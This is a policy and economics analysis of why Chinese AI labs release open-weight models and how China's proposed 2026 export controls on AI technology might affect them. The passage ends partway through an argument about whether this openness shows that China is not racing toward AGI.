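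In March 2024, before Moonshot had published any Kimi weights, its founder, Yang Zhilin, said that if he had a leading model, "open-sourcing it would very likely be irrational". He thought companies that were behind might do it to cause disruption, since nobody would pay for their models anyway. In August 2025, after Moonshot had released Kimi K2 openly, he said the decision was partly belief and partly market strategy. According to the Takshashila Institution, which quotes both interviews, Yang expected open weights to bring in customers, such as a startup that trains a legal agent on top of K2, but not to improve Moonshot's base model.

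Alibaba's chairman, Joe Tsai, has given the most openly commercial explanation. He said open models create demand for training and inference, which Alibaba can sell through its cloud business. He also said companies that only develop models struggle to make money from open source.

Z.ai's record also suggests a financial motive. AI Proem claims, without giving a source, that Z.ai's early open releases helped persuade Alibaba and Tencent to invest. In 2026, when Z.ai was publicly traded, it kept GLM-5-Turbo closed.

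### Why scarce chips make openness cheap

Liang's claim that openness cost nothing could have been nearly true if DeepSeek was short of chips. A lab that sells access to its model can earn only as much as its chips can serve, however many people want to use it:

revenue = the smaller of demand and capacity

Suppose customers would pay a lab $300 million a year for access to its model if the weights were private. If the lab publishes the weights, 40% of that demand goes to other hosts, which leaves $180 million. How much revenue the lab loses by opening the model then depends on how many chips it has to serve customers.

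| Revenue the lab's chips can support | Closed | Open | Cost of opening |
|---|---|---|---|
| $150 million | $150 million | $150 million | None |
| $240 million | $240 million | $180 million | $60 million |
| $300 million or more | $300 million | $180 million | $120 million |

If the lab has only enough chips for $150 million of business, it has to turn customers away whether or not it releases the model, so it loses nothing when some of them go elsewhere. It may even gain, because other hosts serve those users on their own chips and spread the model's reputation. If the lab had enough chips to serve everyone, it would lose $120 million.

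The example keeps prices fixed, but a closed lab with twice as much demand as it could serve would probably charge more. If it raised its price by half and still kept all its chips busy, it would earn $225 million instead of $150 million. An open lab would find it difficult to raise its price, because another host could sell the same model at the old price. Openness would then cost the lab up to $75 million, even when chips are scarce.

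DeepSeek seems to have been short of chips. Liang said in 2024 that export bans on advanced chips were DeepSeek's problem and that money never had been, and two years later he told investors that computing power was the biggest constraint. Huawei allocated DeepSeek 16,000 of its Ascend 950 chips, fewer than it sold to larger internet companies, according to ChinaTalk's *The DeepSeek Thesis*. 凤凰网 reports that DeepSeek first set a high price for V4 because it feared too much demand, and later cut the price to a quarter. One would expect a high price from a lab that couldn't serve everyone. The cut may mean that DeepSeek had more capacity by then, in which case losing customers to other hosts would have started to cost it money.

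Takshashila rejects chip scarcity as the explanation for open weights. It cites reports of spare computing capacity at Chinese cloud providers and notes that older chips can run a finished model well enough. It points out that Alibaba, which has the most GPUs in China, publishes more models than anyone else, and that Meta opened Llama though it faced no export controls.

These are good reasons to doubt that scarcity explains openness in general, but they don't rule it out for DeepSeek. Alibaba and Meta had other businesses to pay for the models they gave away. Until August 2026, Alibaba kept its most valuable models, the Max series, closed, as the example predicts for a company with plenty of chips. Takshashila mentions that Chinese cloud providers were under pressure to raise their prices for AI computing, which would be surprising if many of their chips were idle.

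Scarcity can only make openness cheaper, however. A lab that loses nothing by publishing its weights still needs a reason to do it.

### Researchers and investors

Liang's main reason for openness in 2024 was that it helps DeepSeek attract and keep good researchers. The team behind DeepSeek V2 consisted of people trained in China, mostly recent graduates and doctoral students. They may have liked the idea of the whole field using their work, but DeepSeek had other attractions. According to the leaked transcript, its researchers rarely work overtime and can spend about half their time on projects of their own choosing, if chips are available.

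A company can also offer researchers recognition without giving away its product. ByteDance keeps its main Doubao models closed, but its researchers publish widely at conferences. Liang told investors that keeping the team stable was the one thing he could not compromise on, and that losing people was among DeepSeek's biggest risks. According to 凤凰网, the funding round had greatly reduced this risk. Openness may help DeepSeek keep its staff, but Liang evidently didn't think it was enough without money.

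Investors may value an open model because they can check what the team has built. Chinese startups needed this more than American ones because venture capital was scarcer in China. According to AI Proem, US venture capital firms invested about $100 billion in AI in the first half of 2025, while Chinese startups in all industries raised barely $11 billion in venture capital. Chinese AI startups could often raise money only after showing investors a working product and usage figures. A popular open model can provide both, even before the company has many paying customers.

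This advantage probably shrinks once a company is well known. By April 2026, ChinaTalk was describing Chinese labs as scrambling to attract investors with closed models, because investors now wanted revenue. DeepSeek, an open lab, still raised more than 50 billion yuan (about $7.4 billion) in its first outside funding round, according to Sinocism (2026). But Liang put in 20 billion yuan himself, so the round is weaker evidence of outside investors' enthusiasm than its size suggests. Tencent, which invested 10 billion yuan, also had a practical interest in DeepSeek's success because it had built R1 into WeChat.

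### Customers

Foreign companies may hesitate to send their data to a Chinese provider, and open weights let them use the model without doing so. Meinhardt and colleagues place openness among the main things developers consider when they choose a model, alongside how well it performs. According to a column by Catherine Thorbecke in the Taipei Times, Singapore's government uses Qwen models in its AI projects, and the models are popular with university laboratories in developing countries.

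Downloading the weights solves only part of the trust problem. A bank that runs Qwen on its own machines knows where its data goes, but it can't check what Alibaba trained the model on. Takshashila expects Chinese labs to have more trouble selling agents abroad, because an agent needs passwords and permission to act for the user. The customers who care most about trust are also the least likely to pay the developer, because they avoid its API.

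Alibaba can make money from its free models if they bring people to its cloud. Its cloud revenue grew by 34% in the year to the September 2025 quarter, and its AI revenue more than doubled. Takshashila credits much of this growth to developers who built on free Qwen models and then paid Alibaba for computing. That may be right, but the growth rate doesn't show it, because demand for AI was rising almost everywhere and Alibaba was also selling closed models through the same cloud.

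Openness also has to create a lot of extra demand to pay for itself in this way. In the earlier example, the lab keeps 60% of the demand for its open model. Total demand would have to grow by two-thirds, to $500 million, for the lab to earn the $300 million it would have made with a closed model and ample chips. This is more plausible for Alibaba, which can sell storage and other services to the same customers, than for Moonshot, which depends on its models.

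### Rivals' prices and other people's improvements

Open weights can also hurt competitors. If ten companies can host the same model, none of them can charge much more than it costs to run, and a closed model of similar quality has to compete with that price. OpenAI and Anthropic then have less money for their next models. Kai-Fu Lee, the founder of the Chinese AI company 01.AI, said that Chinese companies "cannot win on a closed-source basis, so they share".

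The best-documented price war took place inside China, starting in May 2024 when DeepSeek offered V2 for one yuan per million tokens, about a seventieth of the price of OpenAI's GPT-4 Turbo. Zhipu, ByteDance, Alibaba, Baidu and Tencent soon cut their prices too. Liang said DeepSeek had not meant to start a price war and had set its price by adding a small profit to its costs. He said his competitors' costs were much higher, so some of them were probably selling at a loss. The main cause was V2's architecture, which was cheap to run, and a closed model at the same price might have had much the same effect. But because DeepSeek had published the design, others could use it to lower their own costs.

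The damage to American labs is harder to see. Thorbecke asks how OpenAI can justify a valuation of $852 billion when Chinese rivals give away models that are nearly as good. But investors agreed to that valuation more than a year after R1, so they evidently expected customers to keep paying for the best model. Low prices also hurt the Chinese companies that cause them, and Thorbecke suggests that Alibaba began closing models partly to avoid them.

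A lab might also publish its weights in the hope that others will improve them. Outsiders have published more than 200,000 models based on Qwen, which supports this explanation if any adaptation counts as an improvement. But companies can usually keep their best changes to themselves, and a version adapted to Thai court documents, for example, does little for Alibaba's next base model. This fits Yang's remark that opening K2 would not improve Moonshot's next base model.

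Chinese labs gain from one another's published work. DeepSeek's training method GRPO, for instance, spread to other labs within months. Kevin Xu, who writes the newsletter Interconnected, argues that Chinese labs save money by building on shared models and methods, while closed American labs each solve the same problems alone. Lee compares the Chinese labs' sharing to a study group.

But a lab can benefit from such a group without contributing to it. ByteDance can read DeepSeek's reports whether or not it publishes Doubao. Openness might therefore help the Chinese industry as a whole, but that doesn't explain why any one company would give its own model away. A company needs a benefit of its own, such as better recruits or more cloud customers.

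### How widely people use the models

If the strategy works, many people should be using the models. *The ATOM Report* (Lambert and Brand, 2026) gives the most detailed download figures, covering about 1,500 open language models on Hugging Face. By March 2026, people and programs had downloaded Qwen models 942.1 million times, almost twice as often as Meta's Llama models. Total downloads of Chinese models had grown from 97 million a year earlier to 1.15 billion, compared with 723 million for American models and 163 million for European ones.

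About three-quarters of the downloads Lambert and Brand counted were of models with fewer than ten billion parameters. In February 2026, six small Qwen3 models had about as many downloads as all the models from OpenAI, Nvidia, Mistral, Moonshot, MiniMax and Z.ai combined. Alibaba could never have charged much for a model that runs on a phone, so Qwen's huge total is weak evidence of what a company gains by giving away its flagship. A company gives up more when it releases a large model, and among models with more than 250 billion parameters, DeepSeek leads with 47% of downloads.

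To compare models of different sizes and ages, Lambert and Brand divide a model's downloads by those of the tenth most popular model of similar size at the same age:

relative adoption = the model's downloads after t days / downloads of the tenth-ranked model after t days

OpenAI's gpt-oss-120b scored about 20 after 180 days, while DeepSeek V3.2 stayed below 1 throughout the measured period. The researchers take such results as a sign that American models stay relatively popular long after their release. But GLM-5, from the Chinese lab Z.ai, also scored about 20 after 30 days and was still above 7 after 90, so the measure doesn't clearly favour either country.

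Download counts are a rough measure of how much a model is used. Hugging Face counts every request for a model's files, including those from automated tests that fetch the same small model repeatedly. A company that downloads a model once and serves a million customers from its own machines may count as a single download. Some users get models from other sites, such as Alibaba's ModelScope. The count also doesn't show whether anyone used the model after downloading it or paid its developer anything.

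OpenRouter, a service that passes developers' requests to many models, measures use more directly, by counting the tokens they process. Lambert and Brand looked at the ten most used open models there each month and found that the Chinese share of their traffic rose from 2.8% to over 70% in 14 months, reaching 72.7% in January 2026. Takshashila cites an OpenRouter study that puts Chinese open models at nearly 30% of usage in late 2025. That figure is lower, probably because its total includes closed models. Neither figure describes the whole market, because OpenRouter's customers are mostly developers who like to switch between models. Most people who use ChatGPT or Doubao, for example, never go through OpenRouter.

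The leading Chinese model on OpenRouter can also change quickly. DeepSeek had 75.6% of the open-model traffic in June 2025 but only 31.1% in January 2026. By then Xiaomi had 27.2%, with a model it had released only in December. Developers who can switch to DeepSeek in an afternoon can leave it for Xiaomi as quickly, which counts against the idea that open weights tie users to the company that published them.

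Scientific papers show who is choosing the models. In *Who Uses Open-Weight Models?*, Dunivin (2026) searched the text of 21 million articles for the names of language models and trained a classifier to separate papers that used a model from those that only mentioned one. In tests, the classifier was right about 89% of the time. Dunivin identified 157,446 papers from January 2023 to June 2026 that used language models for research, excluding those that used one only for writing help or similar tasks.

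Papers that use only one family of models are more revealing, because the researchers had to choose. Qwen appeared in 22.0% of these papers in 2026. OpenAI's GPT models appeared in 44.2%, down from 80.9% in 2023. Among papers that used several families, often to compare them, Qwen appeared almost as often as GPT.

Much of Qwen's growth came from China itself. After adjusting for factors such as research field and date, Dunivin estimated the share of single-family papers that used a Chinese open model in 2026:

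- 37.1% of papers with authors at Chinese institutions;
- 9.2% of papers with no visible link to China.

Chinese labs have clearly won over researchers at home, who might have used their models even if the weights had not been released, because US companies restrict access to theirs in China. They have had much less success with foreign scientists. Papers without a Chinese link used other open models about twice as often as Chinese ones.

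Foreign startups seem keener on Chinese open models. In March 2026 Cursor, an American company that makes a popular AI programming tool, revealed that it had built its Composer 2 model partly on Moonshot's Kimi K2.5, according to Thorbecke's column. Investors had valued Cursor at $29.3 billion the previous November, so it could presumably have afforded to start from another model. Thorbecke also cites a partner at the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz, who estimated that among startups pitching to the firm with open models, about 80% were using Chinese ones. The estimate excludes startups that use only closed models, so it doesn't apply to American startups as a whole.

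Cursor's choice of Kimi K2.5 is good evidence that the model was useful, but it doesn't show what Moonshot earned from it. Moonshot's licence for the later Kimi K3.1 Pro sets conditions for large businesses, which suggests that the company wants more than downloads from businesses of Cursor's size.

### Who pays for it

Takshashila estimates that training a leading open-weight model in 2026 costs about $200 million. A lab has to spend this before it earns anything, and it also has to pay for failed experiments and salaries. AI Proem mentions an estimate that DeepSeek spent more than $500 million in total on the research and development behind R1, far more than the final training runs cost.

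DeepSeek's own figures suggest how much an open lab can earn in return. In early 2025 it published an analysis that put R1's income at an average of $562,027 a day, with a profit of 545% on the cost of running the model. This implies daily running costs of about $87,000. ChinaTalk describes the income as real, but the newsletter writer Linas calls the margin theoretical. Even if DeepSeek had earned that much every day for a year, it would have had about $173 million left after running costs, slightly less than Takshashila's estimate of the cost of training one new flagship model.

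Liang was more ambitious by 2026. In Momentum Works' *Full transcript of DeepSeek founder Liang Wenfeng’s fundraising meeting*, which is based on the same unconfirmed material, he hopes for a few hundred million dollars from business customers that year and says the company might soon make a profit. Companies that run DeepSeek's models on their own machines pay it nothing, so this money would have to come mainly from the API. He also says DeepSeek needs no sales staff because customers come on their own. DeepSeek's fame probably helps attract them, and much of that fame comes from its open models.

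US labs can spend far more before they have to show a profit. Investors valued DeepSeek at about $54 billion before their investment, roughly a sixteenth of OpenAI's valuation that spring. The Japanese investor Masayoshi Son, who helped Alibaba get started, has put nearly $100 billion into OpenAI and nothing into Chinese AI, according to ChinaTalk. Gulf investors have put about $15 billion into OpenAI and Anthropic, and about $100 million into MiniMax and Z.ai.

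The gap affects how the labs work. Liang said that DeepSeek couldn't afford as much expertly labelled training data as its American rivals, and that half of its core researchers were now labelling data themselves. Later in the meeting, when asked how he would spend the investors' money, he said that time was the real bottleneck and that more money would not speed up the work much. He may have wanted to avoid promising the investors too much.

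Openness makes this funding gap harder to close, because labs lose revenue when customers use their models through another host. But it did not create most of the gap, since a closed Chinese lab would face the same cautious investors. The pressure is greatest on companies with no other business to fund their models. Z.ai and MiniMax now also have public shareholders, who will want profits.

Closing a model would bring in more money only if customers were willing to pay for it. Thorbecke writes that China's technology culture "famously refuses to pay for software". Yet according to ChinaTalk, Anthropic has estimated that it gave up several hundred million dollars in revenue by cutting off users in China. Some Chinese customers will evidently pay for a closed model if it is good enough, and Chinese labs face less competition for them because American companies are restricting access.

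## What does the Chinese government want from open models?

Chinese companies publish their models mainly for their own reasons, such as winning customers and recruits. The Chinese government could stop them, but so far it has mostly encouraged them. In October 2026, however, it proposed requiring companies to get a licence before sending their most advanced models abroad, even when they publish the weights for everyone. Official policy on open source and the details of this proposal show fairly well what Beijing hopes to gain from open models and what it fears losing.

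### Official policy on open source

In August 2025, the State Council, China's cabinet, set out its "AI+" initiative, a plan to use AI throughout the economy and public services, from factories and farms to hospitals. The State Council wants new smart devices and AI agents to reach more than 70% adoption by 2027 and more than 90% by 2030.

In the plan's passage on open source, the State Council promises to support communities where developers share models, tools and datasets. It encourages universities to give students credit for open-source work and to count it among teachers' achievements. It also wants China to produce open-source projects with international influence. These measures encourage contributions but don't require any company to release its best model. Alibaba, for example, could support all these aims by releasing small Qwen models while keeping its flagship closed.

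The Communist Party's recommendations for the Fifteenth Five-Year Plan, which covers 2026 to 2030, similarly emphasize using AI. The Party leadership called for China to fully implement AI+ and seize the "commanding heights" of AI applications in industry. This describes a competition over who uses AI best, which is closer to industrial rivalry than to a race to AGI. The Party also called for better laws, standards and ethical rules to govern AI.

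Several ministries followed up with a plan for AI in manufacturing, which they posted online in January 2026. The Ministry of Commerce (MOFCOM) was one of the issuing bodies, according to *Implementation Opinions* (2026), a translation by Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET). MOFCOM, which administers China's export controls, therefore also has a part in spreading AI through Chinese factories.

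In his Shanghai speech in July 2026, President Xi Jinping called for open source and sharing but also for keeping AI under control. A statement from the same conference described open source as vital to making AI more inclusive, according to the Belt and Road Portal (2026), an official Chinese website. The day before the conference opened, a journalist asked the foreign ministry about an article in The Economist that called China's open-source AI a "trap". Ministry spokesman Lin Jian answered that China wanted developing countries to share more widely in the benefits of AI, according to Global Times' *China opposes drawing ideological lines, imposing technological blockades in AI development* (2026).

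Open models suit this diplomacy. According to the Belt and Road Portal, Malaysia announced in 2025 that its national AI ecosystem would run on DeepSeek. A government that can't afford to train such a model can run one on its own machines, and China gets some of the credit even though DeepSeek paid for the training. China has also proposed an international body, the World AI Cooperation Organization, and offers its members further help with technology. Membership would be worth less if China's only open models were small or outdated.

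### Did the government's support come first?

The Chinese government supported open-source software before Chinese labs had any large language models to publish. The Fourteenth Five-Year Plan, from March 2021, encouraged companies to open their source code and hardware designs. That was 20 months before ChatGPT launched, and the planners had ordinary software in mind.

Specific support for open AI models came later. Alibaba published its first Qwen weights in August 2023, following Meta's example. DeepSeek seems to have developed its models up to V3 with little direct help from the state. Its founder, Liang Wenfeng, attended a meeting with Premier Li Qiang on 20 January 2025, the day DeepSeek released R1. The State Council published its AI+ plan seven months later, when R1 was already famous and even Baidu had opened a model.

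Officials may also have encouraged the companies in private, and executives could tell from the Five-Year Plan that open source was politically safe. But if the government had demanded openness, ByteDance and Tencent probably could not have kept their main language models closed for years, and Baidu's chief executive probably could not have campaigned for proprietary models. The companies probably chose openness themselves, and the government then made it policy because it liked the results.

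China's Ministry of Commerce (MOFCOM) now cites open models in trade disputes. On 8 September 2026, US law enforcement and intelligence agencies accused six Chinese companies, including DeepSeek, Moonshot and Alibaba, of distilling American models on a large scale. MOFCOM replied the next day that Chinese open models were available to companies everywhere, and that American companies had distilled them too. The ministry also threatened countermeasures if the US government used distillation as a reason to hold back Chinese AI companies, according to Lianhe Zaobao's *中国商务部：蒸馏是AI领域通行做法 不应被政治化*.

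### The "two loops" thesis

The U.S.-China Economic and Security Review Commission argues that open models also strengthen Chinese industry. In its 2026 paper *Two Loops*, it describes a digital cycle and a physical one.

In the digital cycle, Chinese labs publish cheap, capable models. Developers around the world adopt and adapt them, the labs learn from this work, and their next models attract more developers. In the physical cycle, Chinese companies install AI in factories, warehouses and robots, which produce data about real work that nobody could collect from the internet. The companies use these data to improve their AI, which makes it worthwhile to install more. Open models connect the two cycles, because a manufacturer can adapt one without paying for its development.

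If the commission is right, China could gain a lasting advantage in industry even while its best models remain behind American ones. Restrictions on advanced chips would do less to prevent this, since factories mostly need to run finished models rather than train new ones.

One weakness of the digital cycle is that a company that downloads DeepSeek's weights sends no data back and can keep its improvements to itself. Chinese labs do learn from published adaptations and one another's papers, but American labs can too.

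The physical cycle is more convincing, but it depends less on openness. A Chinese carmaker could install a closed model from Baidu and still collect data in its factory. Open weights help if the carmaker doesn't want to send its designs to an outside provider, or if a closed model would cost too much. The carmaker would normally keep the data, so DeepSeek could use it to improve its next model only if the two companies agreed to share it.

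This cycle doesn't depend on foreign users, so Beijing might prefer that only Chinese factories have the best models. But a lab can't publish weights only in China, because anyone who downloads them can pass them on. To keep a model from foreigners, the government would have to stop its publication, and Chinese manufacturers would lose the open version too.

### Announcement 48 and the technologies it covers

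An analysis published by the Jamestown Foundation, a research organisation in Washington, describes Beijing's approach as "tiered governance". On this reading, the government controls some technologies strictly, supervises others lightly and leaves the rest alone, rather than choosing between openness and control for AI as a whole.

The October 2026 proposal fits this description. Since 2001, China has kept a catalogue of technologies that companies may not export, or may export only with a licence. On 16 October, MOFCOM and the Ministry of Science and Technology proposed 40 additions in Announcement 48. Of these, 23 concern AI, 12 solar power and five biomedicine. The ministries invited comments until 15 November and, in the meantime, required exporters to register transfers of the listed technologies.

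The Beijing law firm Jincheng Tongda & Neal (2026), in *技术出口目录修订（上篇）*, counts six AI technologies that China would ban companies from exporting and 17 that would need a licence. The bans cover, among other things:

- AI that writes and alters malicious code well enough to attack defence, government or critical infrastructure systems;
- high-performance AI agents for use in such sensitive systems;
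- models that provide services after training on China's "core data", the most sensitive class of data under Chinese law.

The 17 licensed technologies include advanced chip designs, AI that helps people find software flaws, and the core technology of large language models. This core technology includes the final weights, important earlier versions of the model, source code, architecture, and methods for training the model and running it faster. A lab that sent only its training code to a foreign partner might therefore need a licence.

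A model's core technology needs a licence if the model meets any one of three conditions:

- training took at least 10²⁶ arithmetic operations;
- the model has at least two trillion parameters;
- the model is at a "global leading" level, which means a place in a worldwide top ten.

The last condition is very broad. ChinaTalk (2026) explains that the ranking can be based on overall performance, a specialised ability, worldwide use, safety or training efficiency. The ministries do not specify which organisation's ranking counts. With one top-ten list for each measure, as many as 50 models could qualify, and other organisations' rankings could add more.

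### How the thresholds apply to current models

Moonshot's Kimi K3 is well over the two-trillion-parameter limit, while DeepSeek V4 Pro, with 1.6 trillion, is under it. ChinaTalk, using estimates from the research group Epoch AI, reported that only four Chinese models since mid-2024 had more than two trillion parameters, and that no released Chinese model had reached 10²⁶ operations by 20 October.

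| Model | Parameters | Over 2 trillion? | Over 10²⁶ operations? | Weights public before the draft? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kimi K3 | 2.8 trillion | Yes | No | Yes |
| Qwen3.8-Max | 2.4 trillion | Yes | No | Yes |
| Ernie 5.0 | More than 2 trillion | Yes | No | No |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 1.6 trillion | No | No | Yes |

The largest Chinese training runs used about 2 × 10²⁵ operations, a fifth of the limit. Pre-training for V4 Pro took roughly 10²⁵ on the earlier estimate. DeepSeek would have to train the same model on about 340 trillion tokens to reach the limit, ten times as many as it used:

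10²⁶ / (6 × 49 billion) ≈ 340 trillion

Chinese labs reach the parameter limit sooner because they are short of computing power, and mixture-of-experts models such as V4 Pro can be very large yet need fairly little compute to train. ChinaTalk therefore considers the parameter count the better measure of the most advanced Chinese models, but notes that a lab could evade the limit by designing a model just below two trillion parameters. Few labs seem to be planning to do so. The Straits Times' *China plans AI export curbs to exert control over key tech* (2026) reports that Alibaba announced plans in September for models with five to ten trillion parameters.

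V4 Pro could still need a licence because of its rank. DeepSeek's models are cheap and popular with developers, so one of them might well be among the ten most used worldwide even if it isn't among the ten most capable.

The table's last column matters most for foreign users. Technology already in the public domain, through an open release or a research paper, would be exempt, so anyone could keep copying the published weights of Kimi K3 even though the model is over the limit. Moonshot might need a licence to send a foreign company K3's unpublished training code. Baidu, which hasn't published Ernie 5.0, might need one for that model's weights as well. The effect on open models would come mainly with later generations.

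### What counts as "important data"

Reports differ on how a model's training data affect whether it needs a licence. China's internet regulator uses the term "important data" for information that could endanger national security, the economy, social stability or public safety if it leaked. According to The Straits Times, the licence requirement covers models trained on such data that also have two trillion parameters or a top-ten rank. Jincheng Tongda & Neal treat data and size as separate reasons to require a licence, so a small model could need one because of its data. *How China's proposed AI export controls could affect open-weight ecosystem* (Shivam, 2026) describes the rule in the same way. ChinaTalk describes the size limits without any condition about data.

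The law firm's reading is probably right, because it follows the annex to the announcement item by item and the other two accounts agree with it. If any one condition is enough, anyone can see that a model like Kimi K3 is covered, but if all of them must be met, outsiders can't tell, because Moonshot hasn't published its training data.

Jincheng Tongda & Neal also describe two exceptions to the data rule. The first covers important data that anyone can legally obtain. The second covers models in which important data make up no more than 0.1% of the training material. It applies only if these data don't substantially improve the developer's core research in the field concerned, the developer takes safety precautions, and the model doesn't reproduce the data in its answers. If regulators measured the share in tokens, 0.1% of V4 Pro's 33 trillion would be 33 billion, about as much text as 330,000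 books. The separate rule on size would still apply to models with more than two trillion parameters that qualified for either exception.

The data rule protects information as well as technology. Even if a Chinese hospital's records never left the country, a model trained on them could reveal something about them to anyone who received the weights.

### How companies could still reach foreign users

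The consequences for a company would depend on how it offers a model abroad. In answers to journalists, which the technology news site IT之家 reprinted, MOFCOM distinguished several cases for a model above the limits.

| What the company does | Rule under the draft |
|---|---|
| Lets foreigners use the model through an API, website or app | No export licence |
| Puts a lightweight version on users' own devices | No export licence |
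| Runs the full model on its own cloud abroad | Licence, with automatic approval available |
| Publishes the model as open source | Licence, with automatic approval available |
| Gives the weights to a foreign customer to run | Licence |

MOFCOM's test is whether restricted technology itself moves abroad. Someone who uses Kimi through an API receives answers but not the weights, so no technology has left China. Jincheng Tongda & Neal point out that sending the weights to a foreign bank, which could then run the model itself, would be an export even if the Chinese company kept all its intellectual property rights.

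Under MOFCOM's proposal, open-source releases would get "automatic licences". Companies would still have to apply, but MOFCOM says they could export almost immediately afterwards. Once released, a model would be in the public domain and beyond the reach of the rules, so regulators who wanted to keep it in China would have to act before the lab uploaded it.

MOFCOM did not define "open source" in its answers, and the best-known Chinese models don't meet the stricter definition of the term. Officials usually call them open source anyway, so the models would probably get the easier treatment, but a strict official could argue that they don't qualify.

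Members of the World AI Cooperation Organization would get further help with exports for training, technology sharing and joint rule-making. China's Ministry of Commerce (MOFCOM) gave no details. Membership could become valuable if the ministry tightened export rules for non-members.

### Registration and the first releases under it

The licence rules are still a draft, but the registration requirement took effect on 16 October. A company must register before it transfers ownership of a listed technology abroad, licenses it for use abroad, or lets a foreign owner take control of it. MOFCOM can require registration in other cases. Companies must judge for themselves whether their technology is on the list, and the requirement also covers exports already under way. Companies must report the recipient, the country, the intended use and the expected value, according to etnet's *《中國要聞》商務部、科技部：擬禁止、限制出口人工智能、生物醫藥、光伏三個領域40項技術*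 (2026).

Uploading weights to Hugging Face does not clearly fit any of these cases, since the lab has no contract with the people who download them. But ChinaTalk noticed that the registration form includes a question about exports without a contract, which may refer to open releases. ChinaTalk knew of no earlier revision of the catalogue that came with such a registration system, and thinks Beijing wants better information before it decides what to license.

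DeepSeek and MiniMax soon showed that registered companies could still publish. IT之家's *DeepSeek、MiniMax 已顺利履行登记手续，完成开源和海外授权使用* cites a 22 October report by Yuyuan Tantian, a social media account run by China's state broadcaster, that both had registered without trouble and then completed open-source releases and licensing abroad. The whole process took six days at most. One of the releases may have been DeepSeek's 17 October update to V4.1 Flash. That model has 552 billion parameters, far below the size limit, so DeepSeek may have registered because it expected the model to count as a top-ten model, or just to be safe.

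State media had an obvious reason to publicise this, since foreign customers were worried about losing access. The report also concerns registration, in which companies tell the government about a transfer, so it doesn't show how officials would handle a licence application for a model they considered dangerous.

Moonshot's next release is better evidence that the new system had not stopped large open models. On 4 November, 19 days after the announcement, Moonshot published the weights of Kimi K3.1 Pro, which has 2.8 trillion parameters. The model had been on Moonshot's API for 12 days, but the company usually sells access before it releases weights, so the gap doesn't suggest that officials delayed the release. Alibaba withheld the weights of Qwen4-Max that month, but it also had commercial reasons to do so.

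The comment period ended on 15 November. On 20 November, the law firm Akin's *New Chinese Export Control Measures Tighten Restrictions* (2026) still described the range of technologies and activities as unsettled, and noted that MOFCOM had not published all the details of the easier procedures. On 3 December, Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer's *China Proposes Expanded Export Controls On AI, Biomedicine And Solar PV Technologies* (2026) also treated the catalogue changes as a proposal. The registration requirement lasts until the revised catalogue takes effect.

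### Is the draft a brake on openness?

The new limits would cover most of the models that Chinese labs will want to release next. A lab that has spent a year and $200 million on a model would need a licence to release it, and foreign companies would have to consider that an official might refuse. Shivam mentions Indian businesses that use DeepSeek and Qwen and now face uncertainty about future versions. Even if the government never refused a licence, the requirement could discourage openness, because some labs might offer only an API to avoid applying.

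In the short term, the draft could have the opposite effect. ChinaTalk points out that labs have an incentive to publish large models before the rules are final, because technology that is already public would be exempt.

The stricter treatment of solar power suggests that Beijing doesn't mainly want to reduce openness in AI. Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer notes that the solar controls have none of the exemptions or easier procedures that AI gets, and may even cover manufacturing equipment. For AI, the ministries consulted the main companies beforehand and wrote in special treatment for open source, which they could have left out if they had wanted to end the release of large models.

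### Leverage

Several commentators think the government wants the ability to restrict models later. The Indian Express' *China’s AI export order is a switch, not a wall* argues that the order changes almost nothing for exporters today but lets Beijing monitor, slow or stop the flow of technology when it chooses. Thorbecke's *No, China isn’t killing its open AI (yet)* reaches much the same conclusion.

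Beijing has used the catalogue this way before. In 2020 it added algorithms after the Trump administration threatened to ban TikTok unless its owner sold the American business, which gave China a say over any sale. ChinaTalk describes the catalogue's recent additions, such as rare-earth processing technologies, as things other countries depend on China for. The AI draft came five weeks after MOFCOM threatened countermeasures in the distillation dispute. HK01's *中國禁止出口限制升級針對了誰？*, a Hong Kong commentary that welcomes the draft, says it gives China bargaining power to match American controls on chips and equipment.

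The draft's rule on foreign takeovers would also give the government more control over companies. In December 2025, Meta signed a deal to buy Manus, an AI agent startup that had moved from China to Singapore, and Chinese authorities had the deal reversed after a security review. Under the draft, a similar sale could need an export licence even if the startup had left China. Global Times, a state-run newspaper, defends such rules as a response to American pressure. Its article *China's dynamic adjustments to its tech export management* gives the example of a Chinese video-generation company that closed its Shenzhen business and moved its whole team to the United States because of US investment rules.

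However, open weights give Beijing less leverage than rare earths do. A factory that runs out of magnets has to stop, but Beijing could only deny Malaysia the next version of DeepSeek, and Malaysia could keep running the copy it has. Malaysia might then switch to an American or European open model, and other governments would learn not to depend on Chinese ones. The threat would be more serious for API customers, whom a provider can cut off in a day, but the draft doesn't cover APIs.

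Beijing therefore has the most leverage if it threatens to withhold future models but rarely withholds them. This would explain why it asks for a licence but promises to approve it automatically.

### Safety

China's Ministry of Commerce (MOFCOM) gives safety as its first reason for the proposed export controls on AI. Global Times' *China’s proposed AI tech export controls aim to ensure safety* reports the ministry spokesperson's warning that non-state actors or malicious entities could use AI that writes harmful code to attack infrastructure, defence and government systems. The proposed ban on exporting such technology and the licence requirement for tools that find software flaws both address this danger.

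The exemption for APIs also makes sense as a safety measure, since the provider can still screen requests and ban users. The Indian Express sees it as a way of keeping foreigners dependent on Chinese companies. The exemption has both effects, so it isn't enough to tell us which one the officials intended.

Much of the list has little to do with misuse. It includes chip designs at 14 nanometres and below, clusters of 10,000 AI chips, and software for training one model on chips from different manufacturers. These help China get around American chip restrictions but are of no particular use to a hacker. According to Akin's summary, companies could not export certain highly accurate systems for detecting AI-generated fakes, although wider use of such detectors would presumably make people safer.

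ChinaTalk sorts the AI rules into those that protect intellectual property and those that protect state security, and puts large models and chip design in the first group. Xi wouldn't see a sharp difference between the two, since he said in 2020 that protecting intellectual property affects national security. The state security group includes controls on technology for China's minority languages, so the officials' idea of security covers political control as well as protection against accidents and cyberattacks.

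Automatic licences are also hard to reconcile with a strong concern about dangerous models. Hacking tests like those that UK AISI and CAISI ran on Kimi K3 take time. If MOFCOM approved an open release almost as soon as the lab applied, it could check the paperwork but would have little time to test the model. The lab could then legally release a capable hacking model for download, unless officials had already classed it as banned technology.

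Safety concerns probably explain the specific rules on cyberattacks better than they explain the controls on large models. If Beijing refused to license a popular model after the model did badly in a hacking test, that would be good evidence that it also takes the danger seriously when doing so limits openness. Refusing a license during a trade dispute, for a model no more dangerous than its predecessor, would suggest instead that Beijing was using the controls as leverage.

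## Is openness evidence that China is not racing to AGI?

Most of the leading Chinese models were already public when Beijing proposed its export controls. Some observers think this shows that China isn't trying to reach AGI first. Their argument goes like this:

1. Anyone who wanted AI to give them a decisive strategic advantage over all rivals would keep their best work secret.
2. Chinese labs publish their best work.
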